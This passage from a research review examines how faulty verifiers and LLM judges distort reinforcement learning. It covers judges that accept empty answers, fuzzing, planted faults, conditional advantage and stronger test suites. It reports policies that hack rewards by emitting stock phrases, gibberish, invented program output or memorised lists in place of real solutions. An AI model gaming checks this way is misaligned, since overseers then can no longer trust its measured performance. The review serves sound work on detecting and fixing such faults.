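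| Same, plus empty answers marked wrong | 94.5% | 0.1% | 2.9% |

The first five judges scored within about three points of one another on VerifyBench, but the worst of them accepted empty answers 13 times as often as the best. VerifyBench can't measure this difference because its wrong answers are model-generated attempts to answer the question.

A list of plausible mistakes would leave out dummy answers, such as a one-word "Yes" to every question. *Judging the Judges* (2024) found that some judges, notably Llama-2 70B, accepted many dummy answers despite agreeing fairly well with people on ordinary ones. The researchers suspected that a judge can compare a plausible wrong answer with the reference but misinterprets its task when the response has nothing to do with the question.

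In tests by Zhao and colleagues, Qwen2.5 judges with 7 to 14 billion parameters accepted few empty answers and had good accuracy, while the largest did worse. The researchers suspect that large judges solve the question themselves and compare the reference with their own solution, ignoring the response. When they removed the question from the prompt, the 72-billion-parameter judge's acceptance of empty answers fell from 88% to zero on grade-school mathematics, but only from 62% to 50% on general reasoning questions. Asking judges to reason first and taking the majority of five verdicts was unreliable. On grade-school mathematics, it raised the 7-billion-parameter judge's acceptance rate from 13% to 88%.

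#### What happened in training

Zhao and colleagues discovered the problem when a training run collapsed. They were training Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge, and the smaller model's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (pieces of words). When they tested the trained model on 5,000 other questions, 94% of its responses were the same stock phrase with no answer after it. The judge marked about 90% of the responses correct.

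Like error C in the earlier three-error example, these empty responses were presumably rare before training. They took over because the judge accepted them on almost any question, whereas a mistake in one calculation earns a reward on only one problem.

#### Adding the failures to the judge's training data

To repair the judge, the researchers had a model write 20,000 solutions and kept only the first sentence of each, which usually restates the task without solving anything. They labelled these fragments wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary graded answers. They made sure none of the ten test responses appeared among the fragments, so the low acceptance rates in the last row of the table show that the judge learned to reject a class of failure beyond specific examples. Accuracy on ordinary answers barely changed.

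The table also shows that most of the improvement came before the researchers added any empty answers. Training on the 160,000 graded answers alone cut the average acceptance rate from 12.6% to 1.1%. Adding the empty answers mattered more for the worst case, which fell from 11.5% to 2.9%. That reduction is important because a policy in training is likely to find the worst case. Zhao and colleagues didn't test the repaired judge in training, and Gupta and Joshi report that after another team made a similar repair, a new search still found responses that fooled the judge.

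### Wrong answers that are well written

Tan and colleagues built *JudgeBench* (2024) to test whether judges can recognize errors in persuasive answers. Each of its 350 items pairs a right response to a difficult question with one that contains subtle errors, and the judge has to choose the better one. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), a review, reports that GPT-4o often did only slightly better than guessing and that reward models scored between 59% and 64%. Since a judge can't accept both responses, these results can't be explained by a tendency to accept everything, and they show that the judges had trouble telling which response was wrong.

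High detection rates can also mislead when judges are tested only on faulty reasoning. In *C2-Faith* (2026), researchers planted errors in chains of reasoning and asked three models to find them. DeepSeek-V3.1 detected the most, but it also reported errors in 29.6% of the chains that had none. Once the researchers accounted for these false alarms, o4-mini was the better judge.

#### Stronger models make errors that are harder to detect

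*Variation in Verification* gives the most detailed evidence on how a judge's performance depends on which model wrote the answers. The researchers used 15 models, GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, as both writers and judges. Each model answered each of 4,444 questions in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning 64 times. The judges then marked eight answers per question from each writer, four right and four wrong where possible, without seeing a reference answer.

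Gupta and Joshi cite this study's finding that Qwen2.5-72B, judging mathematics answers, rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Nearly every judge showed a similar decline, in all three subjects. Harder questions don't explain the decline, because the researchers compared the 15 answer-writing models only on questions that every one of them had answered wrongly at least once. They also used a separate model to look for surface errors, such as self-contradictions, and found fewer in the answers from stronger models.

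Mistakes in the benchmarks' answer keys may account for part of the decline. If a key is wrong, a right answer counts as an error, and the judge is correct to accept it. Such cases should make up a larger share of a strong model's supposed errors, since it makes fewer real ones, but they are unlikely to explain a drop of 51 points.

Testing a judge on a weak model's wrong answers can therefore greatly overstate how well it tells right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a developer measures the judge on Llama-3.1-8B's errors and then uses it to filter the answers of a model like Qwen3-32B. If that model is right 60% of the time and the judge accepts every right answer, the developer would expect 18% of accepted answers to be wrong, but the actual share would be 36%.

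GPT-4o was a better judge than Qwen2.5-7B overall, but its advantage shrank as the models writing the answers improved, because both judges missed more errors. Filtering helped fairly weak models most. On 181 relatively easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B trailed Gemma2-27B by 10.3 points without a judge and by 2.5 points when GPT-4o filtered both models' answers.

As questions got harder, judges rejected more right answers, but their ability to reject wrong ones showed no clear trend. The judges tended to solve the question themselves and compare answers. In 39% of the cases where a judge rejected a right answer to a hard question, it had made a mistake in its own solution. A reference answer should prevent many of these errors. It should also make a well-argued wrong answer easier to reject, so the decline from 68% to 17% may be smaller for judges that have one.

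However, judges sometimes accept even very poor answers. Several of the judges Zhao and colleagues tested accepted an empty answer most of the time. A failure list for a judge should include empty answers as well as errors from a model at least as strong as the policy.

### Auditing verdicts on real outputs

Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, had to check thousands of verifiers at once. They trained a small model to disprove false mathematical statements with counterexamples. Each of their 4,707 statements has its own verifier, a short program written by a language model that checks whether the proposed object meets the statement's conditions and violates its conclusion.

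The researchers began writing unit tests for the verifiers by hand, then gave up. Many of the verifiers take shortcuts that are incomplete in theory but work on the examples that arise in practice, so judging a verifier's correctness from its code was slow and subjective. Instead, they sampled 177 counterexamples proposed by their models, and one author judged whether each was valid. The author agreed with 99 of the verifiers' 101 acceptances and 74 of their 76 rejections.

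This audit measures whether the verdicts are right on outputs the policy produces, which is what matters for training. It includes rejected outputs, so it can reveal both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections. Some of the outputs came from models already trained against verifiers of this kind, so the audit could also have revealed tricks those models had learned, but the researchers found none. A developer could run the same kind of audit before training, using samples from the untrained policy, but would miss anything the policy learns later.

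The sample is small, though. Two mistakes in 101 acceptances are compatible with a true error rate of about 7%, and only one person judged each case. All 177 outputs came from held-out test statements. Since every statement has its own verifier, the audit didn't examine any of the 3,506 verifiers that supplied rewards during reinforcement learning. A fault in one of those verifiers could have taught the model a bad habit on its statement without affecting the audit.

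### Fuzzing a verifier

In software testing, "fuzzing" means running a program on many altered or malformed inputs to see what breaks. Ray applies this to verifiers by altering known answers in ways that make most of them wrong, running each one through both the verifier under test and a stricter one, and logging every answer that only the stricter one rejects. The alterations determine which answers are wrong, so nobody has to label them, and a developer can run the test before training begins.

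Ray tried this on deliberately faulty verifiers for arithmetic answers, structured tool calls and short programs. They accepted 83%, 87% and 56% of the wrong outputs, while the strict versions accepted none. The strict versions' result is weak evidence, because Ray designed them and the alterations around the same list of bugs. Ray also measured how much each repair contributed, which is more useful. For arithmetic, requiring a clearly marked final answer cut false positives from 83% to 23%. Adding a check for contradictory answers then made no difference, and tightening the numerical tolerance removed the rest. Developers who test after every repair can leave out checks that don't reduce errors.

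The procedure also tests each verifier with a search program that tries to maximize the reward. Against the faulty arithmetic verifier, the search earned an average reward of 0.97, though only 15% of its answers were right. Against the strict verifier, the average reward was 0.76 and 76% of the answers were right. The search chose from a fixed pool of answer templates, so the result shows that the faults are easy to exploit once the exploits are available, but not how soon a language model would find them.

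Ray then tested three existing open-source validators. The math-verify library accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers. All 10 mentioned the right value without presenting it as the final answer, so accepting them is a bug only if the task requires a marked final answer. A stricter checker built on SymPy rejected all 60. Ray presents this as a trade-off because the stricter checker could parse fewer of the responses, but in this sample both checkers accepted all 40 right answers.

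The third validator, jsonschema, rejected all 80 faulty tool calls. It failed to parse any of them, so it never checked whether they were correct. It would have received a perfect score if judged only by how many faulty calls it rejected, and the test set contained no valid calls that could have exposed the problem.

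## Training experiments with deliberately faulty verifiers

Researchers can measure how much a verifier's mistakes harm training by adding known errors to a reliable verifier, training a policy on the faulty verifier's verdicts, and scoring the policy with the original. Some have added random errors, which a policy can't learn to exploit, and others have added errors that follow a pattern, which a policy can learn to exploit.

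### Verdicts flipped at random

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems and flipped the rewards for a random share of them. As mentioned earlier, flipping 40% lowered the model's MATH-500 score by about four points, a small part of its gain from a starting score of 5%. When they flipped half, the rewards carried no information and training collapsed.

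Those figures are the best scores from each run, which makes unstable runs look better than they were. This model can also improve on this benchmark with very little information about correctness. When Lv and colleagues stopped checking answers and instead rewarded 40 stock phrases, such as "we know that" and "let me check", accuracy still peaked at 70%. It fell later, as responses grew so long that they hit the length limit before reaching an answer. A reward that ignores the answer came within six points of an accurate one, so the experiment is a weak test of how much verifier errors matter.

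Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3-8B on 374 short Python tasks with three unit tests each, and rewarded each program for the share of tests it passed. Without noise, the average reward on 90 held-out tasks rose from 0.49 to 0.89. Inverting every test result for a random 20% of groups lowered the final average by less than one point (0.01), and inverting 30% lowered it by two points. These estimates are uncertain; at 20%, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. At 40%, the damage was clearer, and the share of programs that passed all three tests fell from 81% to 76%.

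The two studies disagree about which random errors are worse. Lv and colleagues flipped whole questions because they expected flipping single outputs to have little effect. But when Plesner and colleagues inverted 10% of single outputs, the final reward fell from 0.884 to 0.863, while inverting 10% of whole groups left it at 0.883. The single-output figure comes from only two runs. One possible reason for the difference is that independent errors affect more groups. In groups of eight, flipping each output with a probability of 10% puts at least one error in 57% of groups.

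In GRPO, inverting a whole group reverses the sign of every advantage in that group. If a share p of groups is inverted, the average advantage is (1 − 2p) times the correct one. At p = 0.4, the policy still gets a fifth of the correct signal on average, and the errors cancel out over many steps.

This cancelling depends on redrawing the verifier's errors each time a task comes up. Plesner and colleagues did this, but a real test suite or answer matcher doesn't.

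### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

Egashira and colleagues planted repeatable errors in a verifier for sums of three to six decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check these answers exactly, so the researchers always knew the policy's true accuracy. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO, using four outputs per question. They then tested each model on 500 new questions.

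| Damage to the verifier | Accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B | Accuracy of OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
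| Accepts any output containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any output containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors and systematic false negatives mostly slowed the rise in accuracy towards the level that clean training reached. Still, OLMo ended 13.5 points behind that level when the verifier rejected half its right answers. With a systematic false negative, the policy can learn to avoid whatever triggers it. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every response that language-detection software classified as English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repeated words that kept the software from classifying its responses as English, after which both got better at arithmetic.

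The 10% tolerance and the word "Certainly" each caused a plateau. With the tolerance, the policy earned a reward for nearly every output by about step 50, so training stalled even though many answers were still slightly wrong. Widening the tolerance to 100% lowered final accuracy by only another two to four points. The gain before each plateau is smaller than it looks, because some of it comes from outputs becoming less random. Before this training, Qwen scored 53% when the researchers sampled its outputs less randomly.

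The word "python" caused a collapse. The models wrote Python code, which they couldn't run, and made up its output, rather than just adding the word to their usual solutions. For the sum above, one model wrote a sensible script and then gave the answer as −33.05 instead of 79.637. By contrast, models that learned to say "Certainly" went on to do mostly sound arithmetic.

Three repeat runs produced the same pattern of plateaus and collapse, as did shorter runs with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. The same faults had different effects on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions. It never wrote "python", so that fault did no harm. Its accuracy collapsed at every tolerance setting except 0.01%, where it plateaued. The cascade checker that Xin audited also used a tolerance of 0.01%.

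### Conditional advantage

To explain why one word caused a plateau and another a collapse, Egashira and colleagues measured how well the behaviour that comes with each word goes with being right. For a pattern t, such as a word or phrase, they define the conditional advantage as

C(t) = (1/|S_t|) · Σ A\*(y), summed over all outputs y in S_t

Here S_t is the set of sampled outputs that contain the pattern, |S_t| is its size, and A\*(y) is the advantage that output y would get from a perfect verifier. C(t) is therefore the average true advantage of outputs with the pattern. It is positive if those outputs tend to be better than others for the same question, and negative if they tend to be worse.

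Suppose a policy writes four outputs for a question and two are right. A perfect verifier would give each right output an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. A phrase that appears in both right outputs and one wrong one has a conditional advantage of (1 + 1 − 1)/3, or +0.33. A phrase that appears in all four has a conditional advantage of zero, because its presence doesn't distinguish right outputs from wrong ones.

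The researchers tested the idea on three-word phrases. They sampled 9,216 outputs from OLMo before training it and found 148 suitable phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of them. They chose all 29 phrases with a positive conditional advantage and 22 of the 119 with a negative one, for a total of 51. For each phrase, they trained a separate copy of the model with a verifier that accepted any output that was correct or contained the phrase.

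| Rewarded phrase | Share of outputs before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |

The common phrase with a negative value caused a collapse in which the trained model just repeated its instructions. The rarer phrase with a negative value disappeared, and accuracy ended close to the clean level. Both phrases with positive values became more common and caused plateaus, even the one that started in only 5% of outputs. Egashira and colleagues explain that right answers also earn rewards, so a phrase that tends to accompany them spreads as the policy improves. A phrase that accompanies mistakes doesn't benefit from those rewards and can disappear if it is rare enough at the start.

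"Rare" here means appearing in about 5% of outputs, and the experiment included no rarer phrases. Each run lasted at most 300 steps, and a time limit stopped 18 of the 51 runs early. The phrases all came from one model doing one kind of arithmetic. The results show that both starting frequency and conditional advantage matter, but they don't give developers a threshold they could apply to other tasks.

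### Partial repairs

A verifier that accepts fewer wrong answers is not always safer to train with. Egashira and colleagues cut a verifier's tolerance in half, so that it accepted answers slightly above the right one but none below it, or the reverse. This verifier had fewer false positives at the start than the symmetric one because it accepted only half the range, but training with it gave worse results, especially for OLMo.

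The researchers suggest that a one-sided tolerance pushes the policy towards answers that are too high or too low. Suppose the right answer is 80 and the policy can only estimate it roughly. The safest value to aim for is 80 if the verifier accepts anything from 72 to 88, but 84 if it accepts only 80 to 88. Someone working through a list of failures could easily create such a one-sided verifier by fixing "answer too low" before "answer too high", so opposite errors should be fixed together.

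Other partial repairs worked well. When the verifier accepted outputs containing "python" only 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the models stopped exploiting the word and did almost as well as with a clean verifier. Right answers were still rewarded every time, so they earned more reward on average than the exploit. In the earlier three-error example, by contrast, error C took over because the check always accepted it but rejected some right answers.

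Egashira and colleagues also used the perfect verifier for some training steps and the faulty one for the rest. Using true rewards in one step in ten removed most of the damage from errors that caused plateaus. For "python", accuracy still collapsed with one true step in ten, but not with one in two. In most cases, the policy kept the rewarded pattern but learned to combine it with right answers. Every output then passed the faulty verifier, so the policy learned nothing from those steps, while the true steps continued to improve its arithmetic. A developer with an accurate but resource-intensive check could therefore use it on a small share of steps, though this may not prevent a collapse.

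### Ranking a failure list

These experiments show that ranking failures by frequency can give the wrong priorities. In the table of phrases, "reason step by" and "to the result" were about equally common, but rewarding one destroyed the model's ability and rewarding the other left it at 68%. Among the rarer phrases, "add the first" did more harm than "let me verify", although it was slightly less common.

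A list made only of wrong outputs also misses some verifier faults. "Certainly" and "to the result" are more typical of right outputs than wrong ones, so someone looking for signs of failure would overlook them. To find faults involving such phrases, a developer has to test the verifier on wrong answers that share the style, format and stock phrases of right ones, for example by changing only the final answer in a correct response.

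Conditional advantage can help rank known faults if the developer can tell which outputs are right. The developer samples the policy and marks the outputs with a stricter check. For each pattern that the verifier wrongly rewards, the developer then calculates how common it is and how often it accompanies right answers. Common patterns with a negative conditional advantage rank first, since they can cause a collapse. Patterns with a positive one rank next, even if they are fairly rare. But the developer can't use this calculation to find out which patterns the verifier wrongly rewards, and there are far too many possible phrases to test each one in a separate training run.

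### Accurate judges that fail in training

Planted words are artificial, but language-model judges have similar weaknesses. Plesner and colleagues replaced their unit tests with judges that read each program and predicted which tests it would pass. The policy trained with a 30-billion-parameter judge reached a best reward of 0.871 on the real tests, close to the 0.900 reached by training with the tests themselves. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the reward on the real tests peaked at 0.704 early in training and then fell to 0.652, while the judge's rewards kept rising. Both judges recognized more than 90% of correct results, but the smaller one accepted more wrong ones. The researchers trained only one policy with each judge.

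A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of answers doesn't reliably predict how well it will work in training. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems. Math-verify checked the answers first, and a small language model acted as the judge, rechecking those that math-verify rejected. With an ordinary 1.5-billion-parameter judge, average accuracy on six benchmarks reached 58.3%, compared with 55.1% for math-verify alone.

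Huang and colleagues then trained the judge. On a fixed set of answers that math-verify had rejected, the share of right answers it recognized rose from 49% to 62%, and the share of its acceptances that were correct rose from 68% to 73%. But when they used this judge to train a new policy, the rewards jumped after about 450 steps without any matching improvement in the answers. The policy had learned to write a single character, such as an opening brace, or long stretches of gibberish, and its accuracy collapsed. Before the collapse, its best version scored 59.9% with GPT-4o marking the answers, almost the same as the 60.4% scored by a policy trained with the untrained judge, so a shorter run would not have revealed the problem.

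Huang and colleagues then tested the judges on 13 kinds of deceptive answer. The trained judge accepted 35% of answers that began with a claim to be correct or a similar trick, up from 22% before training. It also accepted more empty symbols, but only half as much gibberish. These rates don't fully explain why only one run collapsed, because the untrained judge was also easy to fool and the policy trained with it never exploited it. Chance may have played a part. Gupta and Joshi describe another team's experiment in which ten training runs differed only in their random seed and five collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

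A judge can be both accurate and hard to trick. The xVerify judges, which give a verdict without writing out reasoning, accepted about 1% or less of the main kinds of deceptive answer, and the larger xVerify judge was also among the most accurate on the fixed set. A developer choosing a judge needs to measure both properties, and to keep comparing the judge's rewards with a second check during training.

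### Checking the same answer on a renamed problem

Some shortcuts can be blocked without listing every form they might take. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, studied logic puzzles about trains. The model reads a description of several trains and must find a rule that separates those going east from those going west, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". Many rules can be right, so the usual verifier applies the model's rule to the trains in the puzzle and checks the directions. It therefore accepts a list of each train's direction, such as "train 0 goes east, train 1 goes west", even though that isn't a rule.

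Helff and colleagues added a second check that gives every train and car a new name, leaves colours and other properties unchanged, and applies the model's original answer to the renamed puzzle. A rule about red cars still works, while a list of the old names fails. The check also catches disguised lists, such as a rule written by GPT-5 that looked general but named individual cars one by one.

Two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model were trained for about 500 steps, one rewarded by the usual check and the other by the renamed check. In the first copy's training, the rewards from the two checks rose together until about step 250. The usual check's reward then kept rising while the renamed check's levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. In the second copy's training, the gap stayed near zero.

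A list of likely wrong answers made by sampling could have missed this shortcut. When Helff and colleagues gave 1,000 puzzles to a released Olmo 3 model of the same size, it never used the shortcut. GPT-5 mini didn't use it at its lowest reasoning effort either, but used it on 32 puzzles at medium effort and more than 80 at high effort. A developer should therefore collect failures at the highest effort the policy will use. The collection should also include hard problems, because most of the shortcuts appeared on the harder half of the puzzles.

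The renamed check blocks one class of failure and rejects no genuine rule. But an answer that identifies each train by its unique combination of properties would still pass after the names change, even though it would fail on a new train. The near-zero gap can't rule out such answers, because both checks would accept them. It would be useful to also test the rule on trains that the model hasn't seen.

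### The policy's own mistakes as the answer key

A verifier can also go wrong because its reference answer is wrong. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested an extreme case by replacing every reference answer with a mistake that the policy itself had made. They used Qwen2.5-Math-7B and a dataset by Shao and colleagues, who had reported that training on such mistakes did little harm. But 16.4% of the supposedly wrong answers were right or couldn't be ruled out, so Zhu and Kang removed those problems, leaving 12,769.

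Training on the remaining wrong answers left accuracy on MATH-500 9.0 points lower than training on correct ones. The average reward during training was 149% higher with the wrong answers, because the policy already tended to give them. A developer watching only the reward would have preferred the run with the wrong answer key. Accuracy fell by about 1.5 points when only 10% of the reference answers were wrong.

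The damage was still milder than the theory of random errors would suggest. This verifier rejected right answers and accepted selected wrong ones, which made Youden's index negative. Rad and colleagues predict a collapse in that case, but the trained model did slightly better than the untrained one on a single attempt, though worse when it had several. It did about as well as, or somewhat worse than, a model that Zhu and Kang had rewarded only for putting its answer in the required format. A likely explanation is that a wrong answer to one problem is useless on the next, so mostly general habits such as formatting carried over, whereas "Certainly" and "python" earned a reward on every question.

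Random whole numbers were more harmful as reference answers than likely mistakes were. When Zhu and Kang used random numbers, the model ended up 7 to 28 points below where it had started. Rewards for random numbers are rare and unrelated to sound reasoning, whereas a model often reaches its typical wrong answer through steps that are partly right.

Most of the evidence from these experiments comes from planted errors, models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and arithmetic or mathematics. In a second experiment, Zhu and Kang used mistakes that people had made in a dataset for turning questions into database queries. They checked 600 examples by hand and corrected 372 of them. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters all scored higher after training on the corrected set, by 5.7 to 12.1 points. Verifier errors can therefore still hurt training when the models are large and the errors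 are natural. But a wrong reference query makes the verifier reject the right answer as well as accept the wrong one, so the experiment can't show how much of the loss came from each kind of error.

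## Training experiments with strengthened tests

To measure how much a stronger test suite improves a trained model, researchers can train the same policy twice, once with an ordinary suite and once with the stronger one, and compare the results on new tasks. In the most careful such experiment, Zhang replaced about three tests per task with about a hundred and found almost no difference. Other teams report gains of around two points from stronger tests, but most of them changed several other things at the same time.

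### Three tests or a hundred

Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, a small open model for programming, with GRPO on 250 MBPP tasks. In five runs, a program earned a reward if it passed the task's original tests. In five more, it had to pass the much larger EvalPlus suite instead. Both sets of runs used the same tasks, random seeds and settings, and each run lasted 400 steps. Zhang then compared the models on 292 other tasks from MBPP and HumanEval+.

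Zhang preregistered the experiment, writing down the main question, the analysis and the criterion for an answer before collecting any results. The original tests would count as harmless if, with 95% confidence, they lowered accuracy on the new tasks by less than 1.5 points. The measured drop was 0.20 points, with an upper bound of 0.75. Zhang marked the new tasks with the larger suites. If that choice favours either group of models, it should be the group trained on tests of that kind.

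This offers limited reassurance, because training improved these models only slightly with either suite. Accuracy rose by 2.3 to 2.9 points on MBPP and by less than two points on HumanEval+. A loss of 0.75 points would be about a third of the average gain, and a suite could have lost most of that gain and still met the 1.5-point criterion.

#### Predicting where wrong programs earn rewards

Before training, Zhang audited each task by sampling 16 programs and calculating a "leakiness" score, the share of programs that fail the larger suite among those that pass the original tests. If ten of the 16 programs pass the original tests and four of those ten fail the larger suite, the task's leakiness is 40%.

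In training, the score correlated strongly with the share of rewarded programs that failed the larger suite (rank correlation 0.80 across tasks), and adjusting for task difficulty barely changed this. On the 77 tasks that the audit flagged, 46% of rewarded programs failed the larger suite, compared with 2% on the other tasks.

Sixteen samples were too few to find every leak. Programs written during training exposed 74 more tasks where the original tests accepted code that the larger suite rejected, although this hardly changed the estimated total. Eighteen of the 250 suites accounted for about half of the suspect rewards, so a developer with limited time could start with those. Much of that work would carry over to other models, since leakiness scores correlated at 0.69 to 0.75 between the three model families that Zhang tested.

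#### How many of the rewarded programs were wrong

A program can fail the larger suite without being wrong, so Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that had failed it. Only 48% contained a real error (95% interval 36% to 61%). The others had run out of time, followed a different but reasonable convention, or failed a test that was itself faulty, for instance because its input broke the task's rules. The figure depends on what the auditor counts as a real error. It started at 69% and fell twice as Zhang added rules that excused more programs.

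These counts help explain why the larger suite made little difference. About 15% of rewarded programs failed it, but only about 7% were wrong. If every program that failed the original tests was also wrong, those tests accepted about 9% of wrong programs, less than half the rate in the mildest noisy setting Rad and colleagues tried. On these short tasks and with this model, three tests per task made a fairly good verifier.

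#### Selecting old errors or teaching new ones

The policy could still have learned to exploit the errors that the original tests accepted. In 12% of the groups where at least one program passed the original tests, every program that passed them failed the larger suite, so only suspect programs received positive advantage. If the policy had been learning to produce suspect programs, their share of rewards should have grown.

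The share did not grow during training and was about 15% in both the first and last quarters. Zhang also sampled the untrained models again and looked at 11 recurring errors. For nine of them, the typical wrong output was at least as common among the untrained models' suspect programs as among the trained models'. On the task with the most persistent false positives, all 55 wrong programs were different, so the policy had not settled on one trick. A search for signs of deliberate cheating found none. Zhang concludes that the original tests rewarded errors the model already made and that the model did not learn new ones from them.

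In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, the planted word "python" did spread, probably because it was rewarded on every question, whereas a slightly wrong MBPP program is rewarded on only one task.

#### Replications and limits

Zhang repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B and Llama-3.2-1B. The audit again predicted where suspect rewards would occur, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.70, and held-out accuracy again fell by no more than 1.5 points. Of the suspect programs, 45% of DeepSeek's and 63% of Llama's were actually wrong, though Zhang checked the Llama programs less thoroughly.

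With the first model, the policy trained on the original tests scored 1.6 points lower than the one trained on strengthened tests, measured on 47 new tasks whose original tests were leaky. This worrying result did not replicate with DeepSeek, where the policy trained on the original tests scored 1.4 points higher. With Llama, there was too little data to tell.

Longer runs of 800 steps showed no growth in suspect rewards either. The evidence is good for DeepSeek but weak for Llama, where the test would have missed a four-point rise more than half the time. These runs used the same 250 tasks, so it is unknown whether longer tasks would change the result. The models are very small by current standards, and Zhang makes no claim about larger ones.

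Larger models may pose a different problem for anyone compiling a failure list, because their errors are harder to spot. In an exploratory test, Zhang asked DeepSeek-V4-Pro to read programs and tell the correct ones from false positives. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.89 on the small model's programs and 0.62 on its own. The two sets contained different programs, so the comparison is only suggestive. A second judge did no better on DeepSeek's programs, so the programs themselves are a more likely cause of the low score than any bias DeepSeek has towards its own work.

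### Tests written in response to candidate programs

Ruan and colleagues write tests in response to programs written by models, whereas EvalPlus generated its tests without using the mistakes of the policy that Zhang trained. Their pipeline, EvolveCoder, starts with about 30,000 problems from public collections. A language model receives each problem with a reference program, rewrites the problem to make it harder and writes about 20 tests. The pipeline then runs 64 candidate programs from eight models on every test and records the results in a pass matrix, with a row for each program and a column for each test. In this small example, 1 means that the program passes the test.

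| Program | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Test 1 can't separate good programs from bad ones because every program passes it. Tests 2 and 3 have identical columns, so one of them is probably redundant. Programs C and D have identical rows, though they may contain different errors.

Each round adds two kinds of test. For "adversarial" tests, the pipeline sets aside tests that nearly every program passes, then picks the two programs with the highest pass rates and three whose results differ most from one another. A language model reads these five programs and their results and writes tests for cases that the suite doesn't cover. For "discriminative" tests, the model reads five programs with the same or nearly the same results and must write tests that at least one of them passes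 and at least one fails. A larger share of the discriminative tests than of the adversarial tests remained after the final filtering, which removes surplus tests that give the same results for every program.

Neither kind requires anyone to know which programs are right, so the method is easy to run on thousands of problems. But a test with a wrong expected value can also split a group of programs into those that pass and those that fail, and Ruan and colleagues accept that some of their tests may be incorrect.

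The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on the dataset as it stood after each round to see whether the extra rounds helped. The score is an average over benchmarks that include EvalPlus and LiveCodeBench, a set of recent contest problems.

| Training data | Problems | Tests per problem | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 44.8 |
| Round 0, initial tests only | 18,803 | 10.8 | 46.6 |
| Round 1 | 20,867 | 20.9 | 47.2 |
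| Round 2 | 21,412 | 28.4 | 48.5 |
| Round 3 | 21,642 | 35.0 | 49.0 |

The three rounds added 2.4 points to the 1.8 that the model gained from the round 0 data. The improvement was largest on LiveCodeBench (3.7 points) and smallest on EvalPlus (0.7 points), where the model already scored 88%. Ruan and colleagues report one score per round without confidence intervals, but the scores rose steadily, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gain.

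The cause of the rise is much harder to determine. Between round 0 and round 3, the number of tests per problem more than tripled, and the dataset gained 2,839 problems. Many of those probably returned because the pipeline drops any problem that more than 60 of the 64 candidate programs solve, and fewer problems meet that condition under stricter tests. The programs' average pass rate also fell from 43.8% to 31.2%. Training on a version with 35 tests per problem, all written without seeing the candidate programs, would have shown how much seeing them contributed to the rise.

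### Paying a test writer for each error it catches

*Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (Mohsin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that writes both a patch and a test for each software issue. Each test contains several assertions, which are individual checks on the program's behaviour. When the same author writes a patch and its test, the test often repeats the author's misunderstanding, so Mohsin and colleagues reward the policy for tests that reject wrong patches.

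Some of the wrong patches are mutants of the policy's current patch, made partly by fixed rules and partly by a separate language model. The others are the policy's own failed attempts at the same issue, and using them is close to failure-first design. Each wrong patch fails the benchmark's hidden tests. A mutant counts as caught only if an assertion fails, since a test that crashes would otherwise appear to catch every mutant.

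Each mutant carries a fixed amount of credit, which the assertions that catch it share equally. Before rescaling, the credit for assertion i is

c(i) = Σ w(m) / k(m), summed over the mutants m that assertion i catches

where w(m) is the weight of the mutant's fault type and k(m) is the number of assertions that catch it. Suppose a test has three assertions and all mutants have a weight of 1. The first assertion catches mutants 1 and 2, the second catches only mutant 2, and the third catches only mutant 3. Their credits are 1.5, 0.5 and 1, or 50%, 17% and 33% of the total. The second assertion adds nothing that the first doesn't already cover, so it earns least.

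Training uses this credit to strengthen the update on the words in the most useful assertions. This bonus applies only if the attempt as a whole did better than the others in its group and either the patch is correct or the test catches every mutant.

Mohsin and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model on 230 issues from SWE-bench Verified, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. They evaluated its tests on a fixed set of right and wrong repairs. Reinforcement learning raised the tests' rejection rate for wrong repairs from 73.0% to 87.4% and their acceptance rate for right repairs from 72% to 80%, so the tests became better at telling the two apart, not just stricter. The median test had no assertions before reinforcement learning and 11 afterwards.

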